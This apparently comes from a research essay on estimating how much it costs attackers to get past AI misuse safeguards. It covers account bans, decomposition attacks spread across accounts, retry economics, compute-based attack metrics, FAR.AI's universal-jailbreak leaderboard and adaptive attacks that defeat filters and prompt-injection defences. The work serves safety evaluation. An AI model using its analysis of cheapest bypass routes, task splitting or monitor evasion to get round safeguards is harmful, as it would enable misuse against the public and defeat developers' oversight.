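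### Replacing a banned account

A test of account bans might show that the system closes a misused account within an hour, but the attacker can then open another. Clymer and colleagues' method includes this route by charging testers for each account they would have lost.

But a new account gives the attacker an empty record as well as restoring access. If every conversation came from a different account, Isak and Dressman's detector would have only one conversation in each inventory and would probably lose most of its advantage. They leave the case of attackers with several accounts to future work. Putting a price on each ban leaves out the damage a new account does to the other safeguards.

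*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines how well any monitor can do when it can't tell which accounts belong to the same person. The attacker needs several pieces of help, each of which harmless users also request. The monitor can stop him by withholding just one piece, but if it can't distinguish his request for that piece from the harmless ones, it has to block those too.

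For an attacker who makes one attempt at each piece, they derive the lowest success rate that any such monitor can achieve on its worst-protected task:

$$\text{ASR} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right)$$

$B$ is the average number of harmless requests the monitor blocks, and $D$ is the number it would have to block to stop every task. In one of the paper's cases, 91 tasks are made up of 365 pieces in total, with one harmless request for each piece. To stop every task, the monitor has to block one piece of each, so $D = 91$ and it has to refuse about 25 percent of the harmless requests. If it refuses half as many, the attacker succeeds half the time.

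The monitor can do much better if harmless users keep recognisable accounts and the attacker always uses a new one, because it can then be stricter with new accounts. Retries remove most of this advantage. Suppose an attacker needs four pieces, and each request has a 20 percent chance of getting past the monitor, independently of the others. He gets all four only 0.16 percent of the time with one attempt at each, but about 95 percent of the time with up to 20 attempts at each.

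He would need 20 attempts on average, since each piece takes about five. If each attempt requires a new account that takes two hours to open, that is 40 hours of work. If an account takes ten minutes, the total is less than three and a half hours. The monitor is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the identity check.

Sun and colleagues also tested ten policies on 91 programming tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. They allowed a policy to block at most 1 percent of those requests and 0.5 percent of unrelated traffic. On the main test set, the best practical policy within these limits let 97.6 percent of attacks succeed. Another policy was told exactly which piece each request would provide. Attackers with new accounts always succeeded when this policy kept a separate record for each account. Keeping one record for everybody stopped every attack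 but blocked 22 percent of the matching harmless requests.

These limits are stricter than some developers would choose. If one harmless request in 1,000 asks for such a piece, blocking 22 percent of those requests would affect about one harmless request in 4,500. A developer might accept that to prevent a biological attack, but it would also need to recognise the pieces almost perfectly. Nobody knows how common such requests are in real traffic, and Sun and colleagues created their harmless requests for the experiment.

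This may also explain why their results look so much worse than those of Brown and colleagues in 2026, whose harmless traffic consisted of ordinary coding and web tasks. A monitor can tell those tasks from cybersecurity exercises partly by subject. Separating harmless users from the attacker is harder when both ask for the same things. Brown and colleagues' red team also reused variants of its attacks across accounts, which helped the monitor catch them, though real attackers may be just as careless.

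### Which system does a developer answer for?

A developer can reasonably reply that it is responsible only for its own system. It can't repair another company's filters, and if an attacker could get the same help elsewhere, its own system may not have added any risk. Clymer and colleagues' uplift model already accounts for this by comparing a world that has the safeguarded assistant with one that has only its competitors.

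The reply is convincing when the attacker gets everything from another provider. That route matters for predicting harm to the public, but it doesn't get past the developer's safeguards, so it doesn't lower $C^*$ as defined here.

It is much less convincing when the attacker combines models. Brown and colleagues in 2025 defined misuse uplift as:

$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T)$$

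Here $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of harmful tasks in a set $T$ that an attacker completes with the protected model's help, and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share the attacker completes with a weak, unprotected model alone. The last column of the table on Jones and colleagues' experiment gives $r_{\text{attack}} - r_{\text{weak}}$. Adding Claude 3 Opus raised the share by 39 percentage points for Llama 2 70B, but by only 6 for Mixtral. Its developer could plausibly argue that the model contributed little to the attack with Mixtral, but much less plausibly for the one with Llama, even though the model gave only harmless answers in both.

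Less protected products and replaced accounts are part of the developer's own system, so the reply doesn't cover them. It is harder to say whether a partner's product is also part of that system, because the partner chooses the filters but the developer supplies the model and can set conditions for using it.

The reply also creates a problem if every company uses it. Suppose two providers sell equally capable models with equally weak safeguards. Each can truthfully say that removing its own model would change nothing, because attackers would use the other. Removing both would make a difference, but neither company's assessment would show it. Cooperation between companies could help. Amazon's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits the company to sharing threat patterns with other developers through industry bodies.

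### End-to-end tests of a single product

An end-to-end test misses these routes if its rules confine it to one product. A red team with accounts only on the main product would report 35 hours for the example graph, or 45 if it didn't think of dividing the task, and would miss the 18-hour route through the partner. Graders who mark each answer separately for harmfulness will also count the answers to a divided task as harmless, even if together they give the tester everything she needs.

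Clymer and colleagues' red team has more freedom, because its members may combine answers from several conversations. A developer could cover the remaining routes by giving testers a goal and a budget and letting them choose the products, accounts and outside models. Some testers would succeed without help from the developer's models, so the developer would also need a second group that works without those models, and would have to subtract that group's results from the first group's.

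Developers would also need to repeat such a test more often. Jones and colleagues recommend that they keep testing as long as a model is in use, because any new model from another company creates new combinations. The cheapest route could therefore change even if the developer's own system stays the same.

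## How the cost of an attack is measured

Clymer and colleagues measure an attacker's effort in hours. However, many tests of attacks on AI models report only the success rate after a fixed number of attempts, which leaves out how much effort each attempt takes.

Suppose one attack costs \$40 per attempt and succeeds 80 percent of the time, and another costs \$2 and succeeds 20 percent of the time. A test that allows one attempt per request would make the first look four times as dangerous. An attacker who can try again would look at the expected cost of a success instead:

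$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{\text{average spending}}{\text{success rate}}$$

On average, a success costs \$50 with the first attack and \$10 with the second. An attacker who tries the second attack up to eight times has an 83 percent chance of success and spends at most \$16, less than half the price of a single attempt with the first.

In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) apply this formula to correct answers from language models. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ and its attempts are independent, it needs $1/p$ attempts on average. They then take the lowest cost among all the available models and a human expert. The cost of the cheapest bypass, $C^*$, is a similar minimum, taken over attacks instead of models.

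### Retries on hard requests

An attack with a 20 percent success rate might have a one-in-five chance on every request, or it might always work on a fifth of the requests and never on the rest. Retrying a failed request can help in the first case, but in the second it spends money with no chance of success.

Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, works out what happens between these extremes. Suppose each attempt by an AI agent succeeds with probability 0.9 on half of its tasks and 0.1 on the harder half. After one attempt at each task, nine-tenths of the unfinished tasks are from the harder half, so a second attempt is much less likely to succeed.

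| Attempts allowed | Tasks completed | Average attempts per task | Attempts per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 59% | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The second round adds an average of half an attempt per task but completes only another 9 percent of the tasks, so each extra completion takes 5.6 attempts. If every task had a 0.5 probability of success on each attempt, the second round would raise completion to 75 percent, and each completed task would still take an average of two attempts.

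Huang found the same pattern in recorded runs of a coding agent on 500 programming tasks. With one attempt per task, the agent completed 59.7 percent of them at \$0.70 per completion. With up to four attempts, it completed 70 percent at \$1.32 per completion. The additional completions from the fourth attempt cost about \$10 each.

The cost per success depends on how many retries the tester allowed. It is also an average across requests, so an attacker who needs one particular answer will face a far higher cost if that answer is hard to get.

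Attackers may lack the automatic check that showed the coding agent when a program worked. A novice who can't tell a correct laboratory protocol from a wrong one doesn't know when to stop. He may give up when he already has a correct protocol, or take a wrong one to the laboratory.

### Counting computation

Cryptographers rate a system by its work factor, the amount of computation an adversary needs to break it. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to language models by counting the arithmetic operations an attack uses, including those of any model that helps the attacker.

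They run an attack on each harmful request until it succeeds or reaches a limit of $\lambda$ steps. For each limit up to ten steps, they record the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded, $R(\lambda)$, and the average computation it has used per request, $\bar{C}(\lambda)$. Plotting one against the other gives a risk-compute curve. To compare curves, they use the computation at which the attack first succeeds on half the requests:

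$$C_{50} = \min_{\lambda}\{\bar{C}(\lambda) : R(\lambda) \ge 0.5\}$$

$C_{50}$ measures spending per request, not per success. At least half the requests have succeeded once spending reaches $C_{50}$, so the cost per success at that point is at most twice $C_{50}$.

The experiments tested three families of attack on ten open models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, using two standard sets of 200 and 100 harmful requests. Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal weights to guide an automated search. In iterative-refinement attacks, a second language model revises the request after each failure. Template-based attacks put the request into ready-made wordings. The models had no filters around them, so the experiments tested only one component, the models' training.

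One of the models was Tulu3-DPO, a version of an 8-billion-parameter model partway through its training. On the larger set of requests, the three attacks gave these results:

| Attack on Tulu3-DPO | Computation to 50% success (trillion operations) | Success rate within ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | 521 | 52% |
| Iterative refinement | 80 | 75% |
| Template-based | 41 | 67% |

Iterative refinement had the highest success rate, but the template attack reached 50 percent with about half the computation. The attacks ranked in the same order by computation on the other set of requests. But if an attacker needed answers to 70 percent of the larger set within ten steps, only refinement, of these three attacks, could have provided them. Which attack takes the least computation therefore depends on what share of the requests the attacker needs answered.

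The same change to a model can also affect the cost of some attacks more than others. In the next stage of Tulu3's training, the cost fell by 3 percent for the gradient-based attack, 9 percent for refinement and 37 percent for templates. In another family of models, Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a small version with one about 15 times as large. The larger model took 20 times as much computation to attack with the gradient-based method, but only 2.8 times as much with templates. Most of the 20-fold increase comes from the model's size, since each step takes more arithmetic on a larger model.

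### One defence, three conclusions

Qwen3-4B is an open model with 4 billion parameters. Its developers also released a version with additional safety training, and Ehghaghi and colleagues ran the same three attacks on both.

| Attack | Original model | Safety-trained model | Success within ten steps, original | Success within ten steps, safety-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | Never reached 50% | 189.0 | 36% | 67% |
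| Iterative refinement | 31.3 | 44.8 | 98% | 75% |
| Template-based | 21.2 | 24.5 | 86% | 83% |

*The middle two columns give the computation to 50 percent success, in trillions of operations.*

An evaluator who used only iterative refinement would have concluded that the training raised the attacker's cost by 43 percent, while one who used only templates would have put the increase at 16 percent. An evaluator who used only the gradient-based attack would have concluded that the training made the model less safe, because that attack reached 50 percent within ten steps only after the training.

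All three measurements can be right. The template attack took the least computation both before and after the training, so an attacker who wants to save computation now needs 16 percent more. The new weakness to the gradient-based attack doesn't affect this attacker, because that attack still takes nearly eight times as much computation as the template attack. It would matter if the next round of training stopped the other two attacks.

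The second set of requests gave a similar result, with increases of 57 percent for refinement and 21 percent for templates. The confirmation is only partly independent because some requests appear in both sets.

Even the minimum across attacks is an average over many kinds of harm. The template attack on the safety-trained model needed about five times as much computation to reach 50 percent for harassment, the highest category, as for cybercrime, the lowest. In cybercrime, the attack gained more per operation from the safety-trained model than from the original, so a developer worried about hacking would learn little from the overall increase of 16 percent.

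It is also unclear how much of the grader's computation these figures cover. The grader is an 8-billion-parameter model that decides whether an answer is harmful, and the formulas include its computation in every step. But at the text lengths given in the paper, grading one answer would take at least 29 trillion operations, which is more than the reported total for the template attack on either version of Qwen3-4B. A human attacker who reads the answers himself wouldn't need a grader. Removing a fixed amount of computation from every step would make the differences between the attacks larger, and could change the percentages above.

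Ehghaghi and colleagues also didn't test attacks designed around a particular defence, or any closed commercial model. Their results are good evidence that testing one attack can't replace testing the others, but the figures themselves are weak evidence of the cost of misusing a commercial product.

### A ratio and a discount

Two other proposals from 2026 adjust the success rate for effort in simpler ways. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained a model to look for signs of manipulation across a whole conversation before it answers. They divide the attacker's cost per success against the defended model by the cost per success against the same model without the defence.

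One of their experiments, in which an automated attacker had up to ten attempts at each request, shows why it helps to count failures. With the defence, the average number of attempts per request rose from 3.5 to 8.0, and the success rate fell from 90.8 to 38.3 percent. By the formula, the average number of attempts per success rose from 3.9 to 20.9, a factor of 5.4. Attempts per request alone would make the attack look only a little over twice as hard.

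For seven attacks carried out over several messages, Miah and colleagues report ratios between 3.1 and 122. The highest ratio comes from an attack that succeeded on only two of 120 requests (1.7 percent). With the same average effort, one more success would have lowered the ratio to about 81, and one fewer would have raised it to about 244.

The ratio is convenient because the unit cancels out. Miah and colleagues count messages for some attacks and whole attempts or rounds of search for others, but they can still say how much the defence multiplied each cost. This also means the ratios can't show which attack is cheapest. Suppose a defence raises the cost of one attack from \$1 to \$100 and that of another from \$10 to \$30. The ratios are 100 and 3, but the lowest cost rises from \$1 to \$30, a thirtyfold increase that can't be worked out from the two ratios alone.

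The ratio also does not include how often a defence refuses harmless requests. Miah and colleagues built an alternative version of their defence that cut one attack's success rate to 0.8 percent, compared with 20.8 percent for the main version. But the alternative refused 36.7 percent of the harmless requests in one test, while the main version refused 7 percent.

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, keep the success rate but take something off for persistence. A failed attack scores 0, and a successful one scores:

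$$1 - 0.2\left(\frac{K}{N}\right)^2$$

$K$ is the number of calls the attack makes to the target model after the first, and $N$ is the most it may make. Menon and Cheng count only these calls, not computation elsewhere, because each call gives the provider another chance to notice the attacker. This measure makes sense for a system with account bans, since a count of arithmetic operations leaves out the risk of being banned.

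They tested three attacks on three small open models. On two of the models, an iterative-refinement attack succeeded more often than a single-step attack but scored lower after the penalty. This order depends heavily on the size of the penalty, 0.2, which they chose by hand. On Mistral, the refinement attack succeeded 31 percent of the time and the single-step attack 25 percent. Every success of the refinement attack received the full penalty, which reduced its score to 24.8. With a penalty of 0.19, it would have scored 25.1 and stayed ahead of the single-step attack.

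The discount also measures each attack against its own call limit, so a success on the last of 20 permitted calls loses as much as one on the last of 250, although the second gave the provider over twelve times as many chances to notice. No success can score below 0.8, however long it took. Every failure scores 0, whether it came after one call or 250. The discounted score usefully takes persistence into account, but it doesn't estimate how much persistence adds to an attack's effort or risk.

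### Different attackers pay different prices

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that computation converts into dollars or energy by a factor that depends on the hardware or the contract. This conversion works for an attacker who rents all the computation on the same terms. It works less well if one attack runs on the attacker's own machine and another sends requests to a commercial model, where the provider sets the price. No such factor converts computation into hours of human work or into accounts.

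Here are three attacks and three attackers, with invented numbers. A student has plenty of time, which he values at \$5 an hour, but pays \$60 for each new account. A criminal group pays \$100 an hour for labour and buys accounts in bulk for \$5 each. An engineer values an hour of time at \$100 and pays \$60 for each account, but can use an employer's computers for free.

| Attack | What it takes | Student | Criminal group | Engineer |
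|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search | \$300 of computation, 2 hours, 1 account | \$370 | \$505 | \$260 |
| Careful manual work | \$10 of computation, 12 hours, 1 account | \$130 | \$1,215 | \$1,260 |
| Rapid trial and error | \$10 of computation, 1 hour, 15 accounts | \$915 | \$185 | \$1,000 |

Each attacker has a different cheapest attack, and the same defence affects them differently. If the developer adds an identity check that raises the group's price for an account to \$60, the group's cheapest option becomes the automated search, at \$560 instead of \$185. The check doesn't affect the student, who was already paying \$60 for the one account he needs.

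A tester who reports only a total in dollars has chosen one of these columns. Reporting the computation, hours and accounts separately would be more useful, because readers could then apply their own prices. They could also rule out some attacks whatever the prices, because another attack takes less of every resource.

Skill is harder to express as a cost because it mostly determines which attacks a person can carry out at all. Timm and colleagues compared random combinations of known techniques with combinations chosen by experts. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of the 500 from experts. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 and 231. An expert would therefore need far fewer tries than a random search, but a novice can't become an expert at will and may not know one who would help.

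### Finding a method and reusing it

What a universal jailbreak costs per answer depends on how often the attacker uses it. Let $F$ be the cost of finding it, $r$ the cost of each answer he gets with it afterwards, and $n$ the number of answers he wants. Then:

$$\text{cost per answer} = \frac{F}{n} + r$$

Suppose finding the method costs \$1,000 and each answer then costs \$0.50. Someone who wants one answer pays \$1,000.50 for it, while someone who wants 1,000 answers pays \$1.50 for each, because the discovery cost is spread across them and comes to \$1 per answer.

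Suppose the attacker could instead find a separate bypass for each request, at \$5 per request. This would be much cheaper than the universal jailbreak for one answer but more than three times as expensive for 1,000. The universal jailbreak becomes cheaper at 223 answers. Two testers could therefore measure both methods perfectly and still disagree about which is cheaper, because they assumed the attacker wanted different numbers of answers.

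Published figures often cover only one part of the formula. Timm and colleagues estimate $F$ in dollars for commercial models, but nobody appears to have published a matching estimate of $r$ for those models. Such an estimate would have to include failed attempts and any lost accounts. The costs that Ehghaghi and colleagues report for the template attack leave out $F$, since other people had already invented the templates. Leaving it out is fair if the attacker can also get the templates for free, but it would understate the cost of a new set after a developer had blocked the old ones.

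Attackers can sometimes save computation by searching for an attack on an easier target, but the resulting method is much less reliable. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran the gradient-based search on a small open model and then used the results against a larger one. This worked on 15 percent of the requests in one set and 6 percent in the other, and more searching on the small model soon stopped helping.

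If someone else posts a working method online, $F$ falls to almost nothing for everyone who reads about it. Patching raises the cost per answer, because it spreads $F$ over fewer answers. If the developer in the example patches the jailbreak after 100 answers, each answer from the jailbreak costs \$10.50 instead of \$1.50. The attacker who wanted 1,000 answers would therefore switch to finding a separate bypass for each request, so the patch raises his cost to \$5 per answer.

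## Do the attacks that evaluators choose include the cheapest one?

Component tests and end-to-end tests both measure only the attacks that testers try, so either can miss the cheapest one. The student, the criminal group and the engineer each had a cheapest option among three attacks, but a fourth might have been cheaper for all of them.

### Where test attacks come from

The quickest option is to use a published collection of attacks. Scale AI's *Fortress* has more than 1,000 messages that experts wrote to get harmful answers out of a model, each paired with a harmless counterpart to measure false refusals. Every model is tested on the same messages, so the scores are easy to compare. But developers can train their models on any message they have seen, so Scale AI published only 500 of them and also uses a private set. An earlier collection of 1,000 messages, Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*,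 lasted only until January 2025.

Published collections also leave out attacks that researchers can't disclose. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, describes how non-disclosure agreements and inconsistent reporting channels keep researchers' findings private. Some of the missing attacks may well still work.

Testers can also break known attacks into parts and recombine them at random. This produces combinations that nobody has tried and lets testers estimate what share of all the combinations work. But most combinations will be poor, and this method can't find an attack that needs a part the known attacks don't contain. An expert can skip the poor combinations but may rely on what worked against earlier models and leave out an attack that would work now.

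A search adapted to the target changes its messages in response to the results, so it can find attacks that no collection contains. It takes a lot of work because it has to start again for each target, and it can still miss attacks that a different kind of search would find.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

For FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, prepared in July 2026, Timm and colleagues assembled 67 building blocks for attacks, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They didn't copy public attacks word for word because companies tend to patch the ones that circulate widely. The blocks can form more than 100 million valid combinations. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that one experienced red-teamer put together, with both sets spread evenly over 23 basic methods.

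They had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Trying every combination on every request would have taken more than two million attempts for four models. They therefore screened the combinations in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

1. Try the combination on 8 requests, and continue if at least 4 succeed.
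2. Try it on 24 new requests, and continue if at least 12 succeed.
3. Try it on all 72 requests, and count it as a universal jailbreak if at least 54 succeed.

The early stages should reject few good attacks. A method that works on exactly 75 percent of requests would fail the first stage by chance only about 3 percent of the time.

The grading probably misses more attacks. Three automated evaluators had to agree that an answer was helpful, relevant and harmful enough. Timm and colleagues compared the evaluators' verdicts with human labels on 600 answers. The evaluators wrongly accepted 2.3 percent of the failed attacks and missed 23.6 percent of the successful ones. If they missed successes at the same rate for every method, a method that worked on every request would score about 76 percent, barely enough to count as universal. One that worked on 90 percent of requests would score about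 69 percent and would not count.

The miss rate for any one method could be higher or lower than in the sample, because for the two weaker models in that comparison, the team balanced the sample between answers the evaluators had accepted and answers they had rejected. But the published counts of universal jailbreaks are more likely to be too low than too high.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-chosen combinations | Average spending per random find |
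|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | \$58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | \$278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

On Gemini 3.1 Pro, a random search had to try 56 combinations on average to find a universal jailbreak, while the expert had to try about two. Both used the same building blocks, so the difference was entirely due to knowing which ones to combine.

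Timm and colleagues also found that the expert's attacks tended to do best against the same combinations of model and domain as the random ones, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between their success rates across ten pairings of the two weaker models with the five domains. They conclude that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more effectively and didn't find new kinds. The evidence is convincing for these 67 building blocks, but it can't show that attacks built from a different set would exploit the same weaknesses.

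Nobody found a universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. Filters are one likely reason, since when the team sent the biology requests without any attack, each provider blocked at least 80 percent of them before the model could answer. But the evaluators also missed a third of the successful attacks in biology, more than in any other domain. At that rate, even a method that always worked would score about 67 percent and fail the third stage.

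The test without attacks also revealed that repeating a request can be a bypass that costs almost nothing. The team sent each of 360 requests ten times, as a naive user might. Grok 4.5 gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none. Some of these may be grading errors, since the evaluators had ten chances to misgrade an answer to each request. Still, an attacker who needs one of those 15 answers from Grok may be able to get it by asking again, without spending \$58 on a universal jailbreak.

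The 75 percent criterion excludes other useful attacks. A method that works on 36 of the 72 requests doesn't count as universal, but two such methods that work on different halves would together get every answer. A model with no universal jailbreaks could still give an attacker everything he needs.

### The price of finding one

The figures of \$58 and \$278 are simply what the team spent on random search against each model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker who needs only one wouldn't keep searching, so an appendix to the paper estimates the cost of finding the first. It assumes that the attacker tests combinations one at a time, with a short screen and then a longer confirmation:

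$$\text{cost} = \bar c\,\bigl[K_1 + \bar s\,(K_{\text{stat}} - K_1)\bigr]\cdot\frac{|V|}{\sum_v w_v}\cdot\frac{N_{\text{ind}}}{N_{\text{eff}}}$$

- $\bar c$ is the average price of one attempt.
- $K_1$ is the number of attempts in the screen, which is 8.
- $K_{\text{stat}}$ is the number of attempts needed to confirm that a combination is universal, which is 103.
- $\bar s$ is the average probability that a combination passes the screen.
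- $|V|$ is the number of combinations in the pool.
- $w_v$ is the estimated probability that combination $v$ passes both the screen and the confirmation.
- $N_{\text{ind}}/N_{\text{eff}}$ is a correction for near-duplicates. It equals 1 if the successful combinations have nothing in common, and grows as they become more alike.

The first part of the formula is the price of testing one combination, and the second is the number of combinations the attacker can expect to test. Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents and a tenth of combinations pass the screen. Testing one combination then takes 17.5 attempts on average and costs about 88 cents. If the probabilities $w_v$ add up to 20 in a pool of 1,000, the attacker can expect to test 50 combinations, for about \$44. A correction of 1.5 for near-duplicates raises this to about \$66.

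That correction is hard to justify for an attacker who draws from the same pool. If ten combinations in 1,000 work, he is equally likely to hit one whether they are ten separate ideas or ten versions of one idea. The difference matters more to the developer, who may be able to stop all ten versions with a single patch. For the same reason, although FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), counts 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, a developer might need far fewer than 448 patches to stop them.

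By this formula, finding the first universal jailbreak costs between \$102 and \$206 for Grok 4.5 in the four domains where the team found any, and between \$307 and \$581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who skips the screen and runs all 103 attempts on every combination pays roughly five to eleven times as much. The safeguards and attacks are the same either way, so much of the cost depends on how the attacker searches.

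Grok's weakest domain depends on which of the two ways of calculating cost is used. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives an average of \$24 per find for cyber, the lowest of any domain. The formula gives \$206 for cyber, the highest of the four. One possible reason is that many of the cyber jailbreaks were similar, which only the formula takes into account. Both methods rank the four models in the same order, so the comparison between companies is more reliable than any individual price.

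All these prices also assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools. Someone without them would have to build or buy something similar.

### When a search finds nothing

Suppose a share $p$ of the combinations in a pool are universal jailbreaks. The probability that 1,000 independent random draws all miss them is:

$$(1-p)^{1000}$$

At $p = 0.003$, the chance of finding nothing in 1,000 draws is about 5 percent. A team that finds nothing can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 0.3 percent of the combinations work. An attacker drawing from the same pool would then need at least about 333 draws on average to find one that works.

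Luck makes individual attackers' results vary widely around that average. If the share were exactly 0.3 percent, about one attacker in four would succeed within the first 100 draws. In a pool of 100 million combinations, 0.3 percent is 300,000. The result for Claude Fable 5 is consistent with no universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's pool, but also with a few hundred thousand.

Timm and colleagues spread the draws evenly over the 23 basic methods, so the draws weren't fully independent. This doesn't weaken the bound for the pool as a whole. But each basic method got only about 43 draws, and finding nothing in 43 draws rules out only shares above about 7 percent. An attacker who happened to concentrate on the right method might need just 15 draws.

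The 500 expert-chosen combinations also failed against both models, which is encouraging given how well they worked on the other two. But the red-teamer didn't choose them at random, so that kind of calculation can't predict how another expert would do. It also doesn't cover an attacker who uses a technique outside the 67 or changes his messages after each refusal.

Timm and colleagues express this kind of bound in dollars. Where they found nothing, the sum of the probabilities $w_v$ is close to zero, so the formula would give an unlimited cost. They replace the sum with 3, the usual statistical allowance for an event that never occurred, which gives a bound of \$14,200. They say they are 95 percent confident that, if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker would have to spend at least this much to find it. Strictly, the bound applies to average spending by attackers who search this way,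 and a lucky attacker could spend far less.

They also give the same \$14,200 for every model and domain in which they found nothing, and for attackers with and without the screen. The formula should give different amounts if the price or the number of attempts differs. So the figure is better read as the most that a search of this size could establish than as a measure of each model's strength.

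### What passing the standard means

FAR.AI published the leaderboard together with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under Version 1.0, a model meets the standard only if no known or easily discovered version of these attacks can reliably get harmful help from it. Timm and colleagues argue that any developer can meet the standard with publicly described defences that several competitors already use. A model's failure is therefore strong evidence of a weakness that better engineering would have prevented.

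Passing is much weaker evidence, and Timm and colleagues say it doesn't guarantee security. The standard leaves out some kinds of harm and some jailbreaks, including every adaptive attack. The launch post calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health" and adds that FAR.AI withheld some attacks.

FAR.AI has also broken the safeguards of both successful companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, before. Its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports critical vulnerabilities in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which FAR.AI helped the companies address. Timm and colleagues describe the companies' current safeguards as much more robust but still imperfect.

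Other pools of attacks partly confirm the ranking. In F5's *AI Insights August 2026* (2026), a security vendor's report on its own tests, Claude Fable 5 ranked first for security and Grok 4.5 ranked last. But GPT-5.5, for which Timm and colleagues also found no universal jailbreak, scored only 65 in F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), far below the 95 of its predecessor, GPT-5.4. F5 doesn't use FAR.AI's criterion, so the results may not contradict each other, but they suggest that finding no universal jailbreak with one pool of attacks is a poor guide to how a model will do against another pool.

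FAR.AI promises to update the leaderboard as companies release new models, but the July results are already becoming outdated. By December 2026, Gray Swan (2026), a security company that runs jailbreaking contests, was reporting results for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol on a new public tracker. The company builds tests from new techniques it finds in the contests, which have drawn more than 23,000 participants. This should help it keep up with attackers, though the tests still depend on what participants choose to reveal.

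### One safeguard, several attacks

The result of a component test can depend entirely on which attacks the evaluator chooses. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested one of their text filters on 100 messages from each of two automated attack methods. It blocked all 100 from one method and none from the other. A probe blocked 89 of 100 harmful requests in their original wording, but none after a search had adapted them. A developer could honestly describe either safeguard as excellent or useless, depending on which attacks it tested.

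The guard model looked more dependable, because it blocked at least 96 percent of messages of all three kinds. It was also by far the strongest safeguard against Alotaibi and Ahmed's main search. They then tried a second search, in which another language model read the target's reply and rewrote the message. This search tried a median of 24 messages per request, compared with 720 for the first.

| Safeguard on Vicuna | First search succeeds | Second search succeeds | At least one succeeds |
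|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 21% |
| Voting wrapper | 65% | 19% | 69% |
| Refusal prompt | 75% | 7% | 76% |
| None | 74% | 22% | 76% |

*Each percentage is a share of 300 attempts. The last column is calculated from the paper's counts.*

The second search got past the guard model six times as often as the first, despite having a thirtieth of the budget. Alotaibi and Ahmed think the guard model classifies the first search's messages as attacks but many of the second's as harmless requests.

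By a rough measure, the first search needed about 24,000 messages per success against the guard model, and the second needed about 124. These figures somewhat overstate the second search's advantage, because having a language model write each message takes extra computation. Even so, a tester who knew only the first search would have greatly overestimated the effort needed to get past the guard model.

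A developer who ran only the second search would have made a different mistake, concluding that the refusal prompt is the best safeguard in the table and that the guard model is no better than the voting wrapper. The first search ranks the safeguards in the same order as the last column, with the guard model clearly the strongest and the refusal prompt adding nothing. But it puts the guard model's failure rate at 3 percent, while the two searches together got past it 21 percent of the time, and a third search might raise that figure again.

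### Attacks that respond to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, and 71 percent of the time against the most resistant of four filters. Against one defence, which trains the model to ignore malicious instructions, a fixed set of attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for the adapted attacks.

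The team used four approaches: a search guided by the model's internal calculations, an attacking model that learned from its results, a search that repeatedly altered its most successful messages, and a contest with more than 500 people. For each defence, they chose the approach they expected to work best. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while at least one contestant succeeded in each case. Automated testing alone would have made those defences look stronger than they were.

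Most of the 12 defences protect against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or website that a model reads for its user. Stopping a user who wants harmful help is a different problem, so the percentages don't apply to it directly. Nasr and colleagues also tested each defence in isolation, so their study is a set of component tests. It shows how much a component test can reveal with a better attack.

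The study by Nasr and colleagues is less informative about the easiest bypass. They assumed an attacker with plentiful computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard that would be. They also gave some attacks information that a customer wouldn't normally have, such as a filter's confidence score. Against one defence, the search succeeded 76 percent of the time without information about how the defence worked and 95 percent of the time with full information.

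Whether this matters depends on what a defence is for. Nasr and colleagues don't consider a defence truly secure if a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can overcome it. A developer whose safety case is about novices could reply that few novices could mount such an attack, and that a filter that delays them is useful. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, saying that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers. But the developer would still need evidence that no novice could find an easier method or copy one from an expert.

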